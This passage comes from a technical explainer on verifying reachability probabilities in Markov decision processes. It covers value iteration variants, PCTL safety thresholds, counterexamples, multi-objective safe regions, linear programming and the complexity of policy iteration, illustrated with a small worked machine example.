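A program could run this many rounds without computing an upper sequence. But the bound grows exponentially with I, and Brázdil and colleagues consider bounds of this kind far too pessimistic for most models. A program that measures the gap between the lower and upper sequences can stop as soon as the gap is small enough. Linear programming takes polynomial time in theory and doesn't need a rule for when to stop iterating.

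### Sound value iteration

Interval iteration starts its upper bound at 1 and has to wait for it to come down. Quatmann and Katoen instead calculate an upper bound from what has happened in the first n steps. The idea is easiest to see when a fixed memoryless scheduler has settled all the choices. For each undecided state s, let

- p(s) be the probability of ever reaching B from s,
- x_n(s) the probability of reaching B within n steps,
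- y_n(s) the probability that the run is still undecided after n steps.

A run that ever reaches B either does so within n steps or is still undecided at that point and succeeds later. Let s* be the undecided state with the highest probability p. Wherever an undecided run is after n steps, its chance of reaching B from there is at most p(s*), so p(s) ≤ x_n(s) + y_n(s) · p(s*). Choosing s = s* and solving for p(s*) gives

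p(s*) ≤ x_n(s*) / (1 − y_n(s*)).

The program doesn't know which state is s*, so it takes the largest of these quotients over all undecided states as an upper bound u. By the same argument, the smallest quotient is a lower bound ℓ. For the starting state s₀ this gives

x_n(s₀) + y_n(s₀) · ℓ ≤ p(s₀) ≤ x_n(s₀) + y_n(s₀) · u.

Each quotient is the share of failures among runs decided within n steps. For the state that leaves with probability δ = 10^−6, the quotient after one round is (δ/2)/δ = 0.5, the exact answer. The naive test stopped in the same round at 0.0000005. If a model has several undecided states, the quotients usually differ at first, and the interval narrows as y_n falls. On a three-state chain in the paper, all three quotients equal the correct value of 0.75 after three rounds, although a run from the start is still undecided with probability 0.99996.

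With open choices, each round also has to select actions:

1. In every undecided state, choose the action with the highest average of x_{n−1}(t) + y_{n−1}(t) · u over the next states t, where u is the current upper bound. In the first rounds there is no bound yet, so choose the action most likely to keep the run undecided.
2. Calculate x_n and y_n for the chosen actions.
3. Find the lowest u for which all choices so far would have been the same. The paper calls this the decision value.
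4. If every y_n(s) is below 1, calculate the quotients. The new upper bound is the largest quotient or the decision value, whichever is higher, unless the old bound was already lower.
5. Stop when y_n(s₀) · (u − ℓ) is small enough.

In the running example, the algorithm chooses "continue" in the first round because "rush" never leaves a run undecided. Then x_1 = 0.2 and y_1 = 0.7, and the quotient is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. The choice stays the same as long as 0.2 + 0.7u ≥ 0.5, or equivalently u ≥ 3/7, so the decision value is 3/7. Since this is below 2/3, both bounds are 2/3, and the algorithm stops after one round with the exact worst case.

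Without the decision value, the upper bound could fall below the true maximum, because the quotients describe only the actions chosen so far and a different action may become better as u falls. In one of the paper's examples, the true maximum is 0.5, but the largest quotient in the second round is only 0.29. The decision value of 0.75 keeps the upper bound above 0.5.

The program must still collapse end components first. Otherwise, in the machine with "idle", it would choose "idle" in the first round, y_n would stay at 1, and it could never calculate a quotient.

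Sound value iteration never needs more rounds than interval iteration if both start from the same bounds. It was about 20% faster on average in Quatmann and Katoen's tests on 130 benchmark problems. However, Kohlen and colleagues, who machine-checked their own implementation of interval iteration, report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that affects one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection.

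### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski observe that the naive test usually stops the iteration close to the true value, but does not prove that the result is close. They therefore guess an upper bound u and check whether Φ(u) ≤ u. If so, the induction rule guarantees V ≤ u.

1. Iterate from below until the naive test stops.
2. Guess an upper bound u by adding ε to the current values, or by multiplying them by 1 + ε.
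3. Apply Φ to both the lower values and u. If u does not rise in any state, it is a proven upper bound. If the gap is also small enough, return the midpoint.
4. If u rises everywhere, or falls below the lower value in some state, discard it, reduce the tolerance of the naive test and go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, keep applying Φ to both.

For the original machine with ε = 0.01, the naive test stops at n = 7 with 0.6471. Adding ε gives the first guess, 0.6571. Φ raises this to 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.6571 = 0.6599, so the guess fails. The paper's rule then sets the tolerance to half the latest change in the lower values, or about 0.0029. The test next stops at n = 10, where the value is 0.6599. Φ lowers the new guess, 0.6699, to 0.6690, so the guess is an upper bound. The lower bound has by then risen to 0.6620, and the program returns 0.6655, the midpoint of 0.6620 and 0.6690.

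Unlike the other two methods, this one does not always need a unique fixed point. If "idle" is available, Φ leaves the guess of 0.6699 unchanged, and the induction rule still applies. But the paper's detailed pseudocode, taken literally, discards a guess unless at least one value falls, so on this machine it would reject every correct guess and never finish. In larger models, end components can also make the guesses rise towards a higher fixed point.

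Even after collapsing, the method may run forever, because a correct upper bound can fail the check, and in principle this could happen with every guess. Hartmanns and Kaminski had seen this only in artificial examples. Their implementation finished on all 94 benchmark problems they tried, usually taking less than 50% longer than the naive method. On many of the problems where it took much longer, the naive method gave a wrong answer.

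### What later work found

The early papers suggested that optimistic value iteration was fastest and interval iteration slowest. Hartmanns and colleagues later compared the methods on 80 benchmark problems using two model checkers, Storm and mcsta, and found that none of the three reliable methods was clearly best. In Storm, optimistic value iteration and interval iteration each solved 77 of the problems within 15 minutes. Switching tools mattered about as much as switching methods. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that the earlier ranking came from inefficient implementations of interval iteration or a different selection of benchmarks.

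The naive method was the fastest overall, but it gave wrong results on 5 problems in Storm and 7 in mcsta. A result counted as wrong if its relative error exceeded 10^−3, a thousand times the tolerance of the naive test. The reliable methods gave no wrong results in Storm, but in mcsta the optimistic method gave 2, the interval method 12 and the sound method 13. The paper attributes these errors at least partly to bugs in mcsta's code for collapsing end components. Without the collapse, the optimistic method failed to finish on several models with end components.

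Interval iteration also suits models too large to build completely, because its bounds remain valid whatever order the program updates the states in, even if it never updates some of them. Brázdil and colleagues therefore simulate paths through the model, update only the states on those paths and collapse end components as they appear. They use the current upper bounds to guide the simulation, and can sometimes reach a small gap between the bounds after visiting only a small part of the model. Optimistic value iteration doesn't fit this scheme because it has no upper bound most of the time, and sound value iteration doesn't because it has to update all states together.

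Researchers have also extended the two-sided rule to other models. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies it to MDPs whose transition probabilities are uncertain, where existing methods could also stop arbitrarily far from the true value. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) covers games in which two players choose actions simultaneously. End components are harder to handle there because the player who wants to reach the target may have no optimal strategy. One earlier attempt at a stopping rule for these games could produce "upper bounds" below the true value, and another failed to converge when end components were present.

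## How is a safety threshold checked?

A safety requirement seldom asks for the exact value of V(s). It sets a safety threshold λ, the largest acceptable probability of reaching B, and asks whether the system can exceed it. As a decision problem:

given a finite MDP, a starting state s₀, a set B of bad states and a rational number λ from 0 to 1, does every scheduler reach B from s₀ with probability at most λ?

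The answer is yes exactly when V(s₀) ≤ λ, because V(s₀) is the supremum of these probabilities.

Rough bounds on V(s₀) are often enough to check a threshold λ. After two rounds of interval iteration, the bounds for the running example are 0.55 and 0.83, which settle every threshold below 0.55 or at least 0.83. The check takes more rounds as λ gets closer to V(s₀).

### The requirement as a formula

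Verification tools accept such requirements as formulas of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In this logic,

P≤λ [F B] means that the probability of ever reaching B is at most λ,

P≤λ [F≤n B] means that the probability of reaching B within n steps is at most λ.

The F stands for "finally". If a model has open choices, the formula needs a convention about schedulers. The usual one, given in the PRISM manual page *The P operator*, is that the bound must hold for every scheduler. The first formula is therefore true in s₀ when V(s₀) ≤ λ, and the second when V_n(s₀) ≤ λ. For a lower bound, the minimum over schedulers must meet the bound instead. Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, gives the example P≥0.999 [F≤2 deploy], which requires an airbag to deploy in time once triggered.

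Under this convention, a formula and its apparent opposite can both be false. For the machine, P≤0.6 [F failed] is false because "always continue" fails with probability 2/3, and P>0.6 [F failed] is false because "always rush" fails with probability 0.5. To express that the failure probability exceeds 0.6 under some scheduler, one negates the first formula and writes ¬(P≤0.6 [F failed]).

### Every scheduler or some scheduler

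A designer who controls the open choices instead asks whether some scheduler keeps the failure probability at or below λ. Kwiatkowska and Parker introduce this problem as the dual of verification. It is usually called synthesis, because a positive answer should come with a scheduler to use. In a finite MDP, the answer is yes exactly when m(s₀), the lowest probability of ever reaching B, is at most λ. The machine's minimum is 0.5 and its maximum is 2/3, so for a threshold between them the answer is yes for synthesis and no for verification.

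| λ | Does every scheduler stay within λ? | Does some scheduler? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no | no |
| 0.6 | no | yes, "always rush" |
| 0.7 | yes | yes |

For a single bound on failure, verification and synthesis both take polynomial time. They differ when a formula contains one P inside another. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* that in verification each P may have its own worst scheduler, whereas in synthesis a single scheduler has to satisfy all of them. Synthesis for several separate bounds on failure can still be done in polynomial time. For full PCTL with history-dependent schedulers, the paper describes synthesis as undecidable in its introduction but lists the complexity as unknown in its overview of known results, because the undecidability proofs it cites concern slightly richer logics.

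Even one threshold is hard to check when the scheduler sees only observations and not the state, as in the partially observable MDPs that *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) treats. Whether some scheduler stays safe with probability above a given α is then undecidable. The paper proves that if such a scheduler exists, one with finite memory does too. A search through all finite-memory schedulers would therefore eventually find one if there is one, but no algorithm can recognise every case in which there is none.

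### Why a violation is easier to confirm than safety

By the limit theorem, V(s₀) is the supremum of the step-bounded values V_n(s₀). Hence

V(s₀) > λ if and only if V_n(s₀) > λ for some n.

If the supremum of the values V_n(s₀) exceeds λ, then some V_n(s₀) must exceed λ, since otherwise λ would be an upper bound on the whole sequence. Backward induction therefore finds every violation after finitely many rounds. The evidence for a violation is also finite, and consists of either a number n and a step-dependent scheduler, or a finite list of paths into B whose probabilities add up to more than λ.

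For a safe system, the same computation never ends. If V_1000(s₀) is below λ, V_1001(s₀) may still be above it. A proof of safety has to bound V_n(s₀) for all n. The induction rule does this with a vector x that satisfies x(s₀) ≤ λ and Φ(x) ≤ x. Every safe system has such a vector, because V satisfies both conditions, but the program has to find one.

Batz, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *PrIC3*, look for both kinds of evidence together. They adapt IC3, a method for proving that a system without probabilities cannot reach a bad state. Their algorithm builds a list of vectors F_0 ≤ F_1 ≤ F_2 ≤ … with F_0 = V_0, such that

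Φ(F_i) ≤ F_{i+1} and F_i(s₀) ≤ λ for every i.

By induction, V_i ≤ F_i. If two consecutive entries F_i and F_{i+1} in the list are equal, then Φ(F_i) ≤ F_{i+1} = F_i, and F_i proves that the system is safe.

For the machine with λ = 0.7, F_1 can be the vector already used to prove this bound, with 0.7 for "running" and 0 for "stopped". Φ raises none of its entries, so F_2 can equal F_1, which completes the proof. With λ = 0.6, the list can't be extended beyond F_3, because F_4(running) would have to be at least V_4(running) = 0.6095, which exceeds λ.

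It is hard to choose values for several states at once. With 0.7 for "running", the value for "stopped" must be between 0 and 0.1, or the check fails. A big model requires many such choices, and an unlucky one can make a safe system look unsafe. Batz and colleagues use a heuristic to make them. The core algorithm's positive answers are always right, but its negative answers may be wrong, so they add a second algorithm on top to settle those.

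### Four thresholds for the machine

Since V_n(running) = 2/3 − (1/6) · 0.7^(n−1), the value exceeds λ as soon as 0.7^(n−1) < 4 − 6λ.

| λ | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | unsafe | V_3 = 0.585, but V_4 = 0.6095 |
| 0.65 | unsafe | V_7 = 0.6471, but V_8 = 0.6529 |
| 2/3 | safe, with equality | x(running) = 2/3 |
| 0.7 | safe | x(running) = 0.7, which Φ lowers to 0.69 |

With λ = 0.6, the machine meets the requirement for deadlines of up to three steps and violates it for longer ones. So P≤0.6 [F≤3 failed] is true, while P≤0.6 [F≤4 failed] and P≤0.6 [F failed] are false.

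The first violation comes at 8 steps for λ = 0.65, 11 for 0.66, 17 for 0.666 and 30 for 0.66666. The number of steps grows without bound as λ approaches 2/3 from below.

For λ = 0.7, interval iteration would also produce a proof after seven rounds, but the induction rule requires only one application of Φ, given the right guess.

At λ = 2/3 the condition becomes 0.7^(n−1) < 0, which no n satisfies. The lower values always stay below the threshold, as they do for λ = 0.7, so they can't settle the question. The upper bounds of interval iteration can't settle it either, because they always stay above 2/3. The vector with x(running) = 2/3 proves safety, but a program that only narrows the interval never reaches it, so this boundary case needs an exact method such as linear programming.

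Checks at different thresholds can also bracket the value. If the answer is "no" at 0.65 and "yes" at 0.7, V(running) is above 0.65 and at most 0.7. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, do this for systems in which a neural network chooses the actions. Their algorithm decides whether the network's policy keeps the failure probability within a desired upper bound, and repeated runs yield upper and lower bounds on that probability. In their experiments, these bounds were informative, whereas translating the problem for existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective.

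### "At most λ" and "below λ"

The formula P<λ [F B] requires the probability of reaching B to be below λ under every scheduler. In a finite MDP some scheduler attains the worst-case probability V(s₀), so the formula is true exactly when V(s₀) < λ. Its truth value differs from that of P≤λ [F B] only when V(s₀) = λ. The machine satisfies "at most 2/3" but not "below 2/3", because under "always continue", a worst-case scheduler, it fails with probability exactly 2/3.

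The scheduler "always continue" is enough to refute "below 2/3". No finite deadline or finite list of paths can refute it, because V_n(running) stays below 2/3 for every n.

In infinite models, unlike finite ones, V(s₀) can equal λ even if every scheduler's reachability probability is below λ. This happens in Strauch's example with λ = 1, where the supremum is 1 but no scheduler attains it.

The equality V(s₀) = λ is common and easy to check when λ = 0. The value V(s₀) is 0 if and only if no path leads from s₀ to B, which a graph search can decide without any arithmetic on probabilities.

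### What a checker returns when the answer is no

A "no" alone doesn't help a developer find the fault. One path into B fully explains the failure in a system without probabilities, but is rarely enough in a system with them. In the machine, the most likely path to failure is to rush and fail at once, which has probability 0.5, so no single path refutes λ = 0.6.

First, a checker can return a scheduler. According to the *Adversaries* page of PRISM's manual, the tool can generate an optimal scheduler when it computes a maximum probability. A separate program can then recompute the failure probability under that scheduler. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that, essentially by definition, some scheduler always witnesses a lower bound on the maximum.

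A scheduler for a large model may cover millions of states, most of which have little to do with the failure. One way to narrow it down is to list paths. If the machine continues three times and then rushes, it can fail at any of the four steps, and these four paths have a total probability of

0.2 + 0.14 + 0.098 + 0.1715 = 0.6095.

Such lists get long. Under "always continue", it takes 7 paths to exceed 0.6, 11 to exceed 0.65 and 26 to exceed 0.6666, although they all go round the same loop. *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues) cites a result that the number of paths can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

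A critical subsystem is a part of the model that is enough to show that the threshold λ is exceeded. It keeps the starting state, some of the other states and some of the actions. The remaining transitions keep their original probabilities, and a run that would have taken a deleted transition counts as not failing. Deleting parts therefore cannot raise the probability of reaching B. If some scheduler still reaches B with probability above λ in the subsystem, then V(s₀) > λ in the full model.

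For the machine and λ = 0.6, a subsystem with only the states "running" and "failed" and the action "continue" is enough to show that the threshold is exceeded. From "running", the machine fails with probability 0.2 and stays in "running" with probability 0.7. The remaining 0.1 leaves the subsystem and is not counted. The subsystem's failure probability is therefore 2/3, so the same two states work for every threshold below 2/3, however many paths would be needed to show this by listing them.

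Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a seven-state MDP and λ = 0.6. From the start, the system moves with probability 0.7 to a state from which one action leads to the target, after some repetitions, with certainty. The start, this state and the target form a critical subsystem with probability 0.7. (The paper gives the maximum for the whole model as 0.9, but this is too low. Runs that take the other branch can also get to the second state by a suitable choice of action, so the maximum is 1. The counterexample is valid either way.)

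A smaller subsystem is easier to read, but finding the smallest is hard. For MDPs, deciding whether a critical subsystem with at most k states exists is NP-complete. Wimmer and colleagues solve the problem with mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each state has one variable that is 1 if the state is in the subsystem and 0 otherwise, and another for its failure probability. As with "idle" in the modified machine, two states whose chosen actions lead only to each other could be assigned any failure probability, even 1. Extra constraints prevent this by forcing the chosen actions to make progress towards the target.

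The table compares their results with the best from DiPro, an older tool that uses heuristics. Both had an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | States | Smallest subsystem found | Time | DiPro's subsystem | DiPro's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 15 | 2,167 s | 25 | 0.6 s |
| Network protocol, smaller | 7,958 | 410 | 1,343 s | 788 | 5.8 s |
| Network protocol, larger | 66,718 | 415 | 2,364 s | 518 | 4.4 s |
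| Leader election | 3,172 | 215, not proved smallest | over 1 hour | none | out of memory |

The targets in these models are desirable events, such as delivering every message, and all have a maximum probability of 1. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the requirements were bound to fail, so the experiments test the method and don't reveal faults in the protocols. They suggest that a few hundred states can be enough to explain a violation in a model with tens of thousands. For leader election, the solver found a subsystem with 215 states but could only prove that a subsystem needs at least 10 states to explain the violation, so the minimum could be far below 215.

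A vector that certifies a lower bound on a probability can also identify a subsystem. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the states where the vector is positive form a subsystem that meets the same bound. For "always continue", the vector with 2/3 for "running", 1 for "failed" and 0 for "stopped" is positive at the two states above, "running" and "failed".

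### Several kinds of harm

Some failures are worse than others. Suppose a stopped machine also causes a loss, one fifth as large as a failed one, and the requirement is

P(failed) + 0.2 · P(stopped) ≤ 0.75.

The machine meets the requirement because the highest weighted total of the two harms is 0.733, under "always continue". Checking the harms separately overestimates this total. The highest failure probability is 2/3, under "always continue", and the highest stopping probability is 1/2, under "always rush". Their weighted sum is 2/3 + 0.1, or about 0.767, which exceeds the threshold, but no scheduler attains both maxima.

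Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) study the general problem in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. There are d absorbing failure states, and each scheduler produces a vector (p_1, …, p_d) of the probabilities of ending in each. Every such vector must lie in a given safe region S. S must be convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If S contains a vector, it must also contain every non-negative vector obtained by lowering one or more of that vector's coordinates.

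If S only limits each p_i separately, d ordinary threshold checks are enough. A limit on a weighted total Σ w_i p_i needs only one, because the total can be written as an ordinary reachability probability. To do this, let failure state i lead to a new bad state with probability w_i and otherwise to a safe end state. The probability of reaching the new bad state is then Σ w_i p_i.

Other regions take more work to check. In one of the paper's examples, a single choice between two actions determines the probabilities p_1 and p_2 of two kinds of failure. They are 0.005 and 0.005 under the first action, and 0.009 and 0.001 under the second. The safety requirement is that two independent runs with the same choice end in the same kind of failure with probability at most θ, so the safe region is p_1² + p_2² ≤ θ.

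### Mixing schedulers

A scheduler can choose at random between two others at the start, which gives a weighted average of their vectors. The attainable vectors therefore form a convex set. Since S is also convex, mixing two schedulers whose vectors lie in S gives another vector in S. Verification therefore only has to consider the deterministic memoryless schedulers that give the corners of the attainable set, though there can be exponentially many of them.

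In synthesis, mixing policies can satisfy limits that no single policy in the mix satisfies. Suppose a designer wants the machine to fail with probability at most 0.6 and to stop with probability at most 0.45. "Always rush" gives 0.5 and 0.5, which exceeds the stopping limit, and "always continue" gives 0.667 and 0.333, which exceeds the failure limit. Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin gives 0.583 and 0.417, which satisfies both limits.

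In *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026), Verscht, Mertens and colleagues construct such mixtures for programs with open choices. In one example, a robot must travel five units, moving either quickly with a 30% risk of failure per step or slowly with a 5% risk. To succeed with probability 0.74 and have 2.09 units of time left on average, it follows a cautious plan with probability 0.4 and a faster one with probability 0.6.

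### A refinement loop for safe regions

Bao and colleagues verify a safe region with a loop they credit to Watanabe and Unno, who designed it earlier in 2026 for probabilistic programs with infinitely many states. The loop maintains a region U that contains every attainable vector.

1. Start with all non-negative vectors whose entries add up to at most 1.
2. If every corner of U lies in S, report "safe". Because S is convex, it then contains all of U.
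3. Otherwise, choose weights w_1, …, w_d that add up to 1. Compute an upper bound u on Σ w_i p_i over all schedulers, and a vector that some scheduler attains or exceeds in every coordinate.
4. If this vector lies outside S, report "unsafe".
5. Otherwise, remove from U all points with Σ w_i p_i > u and go back to step 2.

In the example with two actions and θ = 0.0001, U at first contains vectors as bad as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two queries, one for each failure, establish p_1 ≤ 0.009 and p_2 ≤ 0.005. The worst corner is now (0.009, 0.005), whose sum of squares, 0.000106, is above θ. A third query, with weights in the ratio 9 to 5, yields 9p_1 + 5p_2 ≤ 0.086, which excludes this corner. The worst remaining corner is (0.009, 0.001), whose sum of squares, 0.000082, is below θ, so the system is safe. If θ were 0.00008, the first query would be enough to show that the system is unsafe, because the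 second action attains 0.000082.

Each query is a full worst-case analysis of the model, so the choice of weights matters. Watanabe and Unno's rule finds the corner of U farthest from S in Euclidean distance and takes the weights from the direction of the shortest line between that corner and S. Bao and colleagues add two rules. One measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The other, the gauge rule, finds the corner that S would have to grow by the largest factor to reach, and takes the weights from the slope of S's boundary where the line from the origin to that corner crosses it.

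Suppose S requires p_1 + p_2 ≤ 1/4, and U so far allows p_1 up to 3/4 and p_2 up to 1/4. The Euclidean rule gives the weights 2/3 and 1/3, and the coordinate rule gives 1 and 0. The gauge rule gives 1/2 and 1/2, so its query maximizes p_1 + p_2. If the model checker computes this maximum precisely enough, no other query is needed to decide the case.

The paper tests the rules on 24 cases, half of them safe, with four to ten kinds of failure and at most 50 queries per case. It compares the rules with two older methods, which approximate the whole set of attainable vectors and ignore S when choosing a query.

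| Method | Cases decided | Queries | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge rule | 24 | 102 | 140 s |
| Euclidean rule | 22 | 305 | 3,405 s |
| Coordinate rule | 21 | 342 | 957 s |
| Older method, polyhedral gauge | 18 | 502 | 6,057 s |
| Older method, epsilon indicator | 14 | 650 | 6,830 s |

Unsafe cases took fewer queries than safe ones. The gauge rule needed 24 queries for the 12 unsafe cases and 78 for the 12 safe ones, while the Euclidean rule needed 58 and 247. On the four unsafe grid models, every method finished after a single query.

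The differences in queries are better evidence about the rules than the differences in time. The Euclidean rule spent over 90% of its time choosing weights, because the implementation solves a separate optimisation problem for each choice. Some of the undecided cases came from numerical failures rather than the limit on queries. Bao and colleagues built the test models themselves because they knew of no existing collection. The gauge rule's lead may be smaller on regions of other shapes, since all the safe regions tested come from one family of quadratic formulas. The gauge rule also can't handle a requirement that some failure have probability exactly 0, because scaling S up by any factor would still not allow that failure.

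## How hard is it to compute the exact value?

A threshold λ that equals V(s₀) calls for the exact value, which linear programming finds in polynomial time. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear constraints. The one for V has a variable x_s for every state s:

minimise Σ_s x_s subject to

- x_s = 1 for every s in B,
- x_s ≥ 0 for every s outside B,
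- x_s ≥ Σ_t δ(s, a, t) · x_t for every s outside B and every action a available in s.

The last line replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, because a number is at least the maximum of several others exactly when it is at least each of them.

The constraints require x ≥ 0 and Φ(x) ≤ x. By the induction rule, V ≤ x in every state for every such x. V also satisfies the constraints, so any other feasible x has a larger sum. The optimum is therefore V, the least fixed point of Φ.

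For the machine, the constraints are x_running ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · x_stopped for "rush" and x_running ≥ 0.2 + 0.7 · x_running + 0.1 · x_stopped for "continue". The smallest allowed value of x_stopped is 0, which leaves

x_running ≥ 0.5 and x_running ≥ 0.2 + 0.7 · x_running.

The second inequality gives x_running ≥ 2/3, so the minimum is 2/3. If we add the action "idle", the program gains only the constraint x_running ≥ x_running, which always holds. The program still returns 2/3, and we don't need to collapse end components.

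The linear program for the lowest probability of failure maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities. The vector that is 1 everywhere would satisfy all of them, so the modeller must first set x_s to 0 in every state from which some scheduler can avoid B with certainty.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) interprets the dual for MDPs as a flow through the states. In the example, let r and c be the expected number of times the scheduler rushes and continues, starting from "running". The machine is in "running" once at the start and again after 70% of attempts to continue, so r + c = 1 + 0.7c. The dual maximises 0.5r + 0.2c, the probability of failure. Always rushing gives r = 1 and a value of 0.5, while always continuing gives c = 10/3 and a value of 2/3.

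### Polynomial time

The linear program for V has one variable per state and roughly one constraint per action. Khachiyan in 1979 and Karmarkar in 1984 found algorithms that solve any linear program in time polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and digits in the input. A checker can therefore compute V(s₀) exactly and compare it with λ in polynomial time, even if the two are equal. According to Hartmanns and colleagues, linear programming is the only known approach to MDPs with this guarantee.

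In those algorithms, the number of arithmetic operations depends on how many digits the probabilities have. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, it is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone. On 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described finding such an algorithm for all linear programs as an open question. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved it the following month with a machine-checked proof. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) calls this the end of an era. Littman and colleagues point out that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs immediately gives one for MDPs.

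Parallel computers probably can't speed up the problem dramatically. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving MDPs is P-complete, so a fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem in P, which most researchers think unlikely. One can show this hardness by turning a logic circuit into an MDP. Each gate becomes a state, true inputs become bad states, and false inputs become safe ends. At an OR gate, the scheduler chooses which input to move to. At an AND gate, chance picks each of the two inputs with probability 1/2. A gate then has value 1 if its output is true and at most 1 − 2^(−d) if it is false, where d is the depth of the circuit, so checking whether the output gate's value exceeds 1 − 2^(−d) evaluates the circuit.

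### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration, from 1960, searches through the deterministic memoryless schedulers directly:

1. Start with any deterministic memoryless scheduler.
2. Compute its probability x(s) of reaching B from every state s, by solving a system of linear equations.
3. In each state outside B, compare the averages of x over the next states for all available actions. If another action has a higher average than the current one, switch to the best.
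4. If no state has switched, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For the machine, suppose the algorithm starts with "always rush", which gives x(running) = 0.5. "Continue" has a higher average, 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.55, so the scheduler switches to "always continue", which gives x(running) = 2/3. "Rush" still has an average of only 0.5, so the algorithm stops with 2/3 as the exact worst case.

When the algorithm stops, x solves the Bellman equation, and the scheduler is the worst possible by Blackwell's test. The algorithm always stops because there are only finitely many schedulers and none can repeat, since each round with a switch raises the value of some state and lowers none.

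This depends on keeping the current action when there is a tie. In the machine with "idle", if the scheduler always continues, "continue" and "idle" both have an average of 2/3. If the program switched to "idle", the failure probability would drop to 0, "rush" would become the best action, and the search would cycle forever.

According to Littman and colleagues, a round takes about N³ operations for step 2 and M · N² for step 3, with N states and M actions. The running time is therefore polynomial if the number of rounds is, but the number of rounds is exponential in the worst case. They describe an example by Melekopoglou and Condon for a variant that changes the scheduler in only one state per round, the first state in a fixed order where an improvement is possible. On this example with N states, the variant goes through 2^(N/2−2) schedulers, although the first and the last differ in just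 one state.

It was not known whether standard policy iteration always takes polynomially many rounds until Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, constructed MDPs with undiscounted rewards that require exponentially many. Discounting guarantees polynomially many rounds only if the discount factor is fixed in advance. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, let the discount factor approach 1 as the model grows. Their models are deterministic and have at most two actions per state, yet the algorithm steps through schedulers that encode the binary numbers in order, which takes exponentially many rounds. Switching only the action with the largest improvement takes polynomially many rounds on deterministic models, so improving every state at once can be exponentially slower.

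That construction relies on rewards. For reachability without chance, every value is 0 or 1. Each round except the last adds at least one state with value 1, so N + 1 rounds are enough.

### Rounding to the exact value

Value iteration can also need exponentially many rounds. In the two-branch model of Haddad and Monmege, a run reaches the end of a branch of length k with probability only 2^(−k) per attempt, so the number of rounds needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with k.

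Although the step-bounded values may never reach V, a program can recover V from a close enough approximation. Some deterministic memoryless scheduler attains V, so V solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. This system gives an upper bound D on the denominator of V(s). Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so an interval narrower than 1/D² contains at most one such fraction.

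In the machine, a deterministic memoryless scheduler fails with probability p/(1 − q), where p is the chance of failing in one step and q the chance of still running. Both are multiples of 1/10, so this probability is a fraction of whole numbers with a denominator of at most 10. Two different such fractions are at least 1/90, or about 0.011, apart. After 12 rounds, interval iteration places V(running) between 0.6634 and 0.6713. This interval is narrower than 1/90, so 2/3 is the only such fraction in it.

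For larger models, D has polynomially many digits, but the slow convergence can still make the number of rounds exponential. Hartmanns and colleagues consider waiting that long impractical.

### A deadline can make the problem harder

One might expect a deadline to simplify matters, since backward induction then gives the exact value after n rounds. Whether it does depends on the size of n. Balaji and colleagues study the following decision problem:

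given a finite MDP, a starting state s₀, a target state, an action a available in s₀ and a number n written in binary, does some scheduler that attains V_n(s₀) choose a first?

Action a is an optimal first action exactly when Σ_t δ(s₀, a, t) · V_{n−1}(t) = V_n(s₀). For the machine, "continue" is an optimal first action if and only if n ≥ 2.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem is P-complete if n is at most polynomial in the size of the model. But a deadline of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write, so the number of rounds can be exponential in the length of the input. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis knew that exponential time is enough. About thirty years later, Balaji and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm,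 so this one has none either.

The proof shows that backward induction can simulate any computer program that runs for exponentially many steps:

1. Two whole numbers store the program's memory, with three binary digits per symbol. Additions, subtractions and comparisons are enough to read and change it.
2. A fixed list of updates, which uses only maxima, sums and differences, replaces the program. Every update runs in every round, but the maxima cancel the effect of all instructions except the current one.
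3. A common offset, added to all variables, removes the subtractions.
4. Each variable becomes a state of an MDP, and each option in a maximum becomes an action.
5. A last change to the model turns "at the target after exactly n steps" into "at the target within n steps".

An example from the paper illustrates the fourth step. Two variables start at x = 0 and y = 1, and each round replaces them simultaneously by

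x := max(x + y, y + y) and y := x + x.

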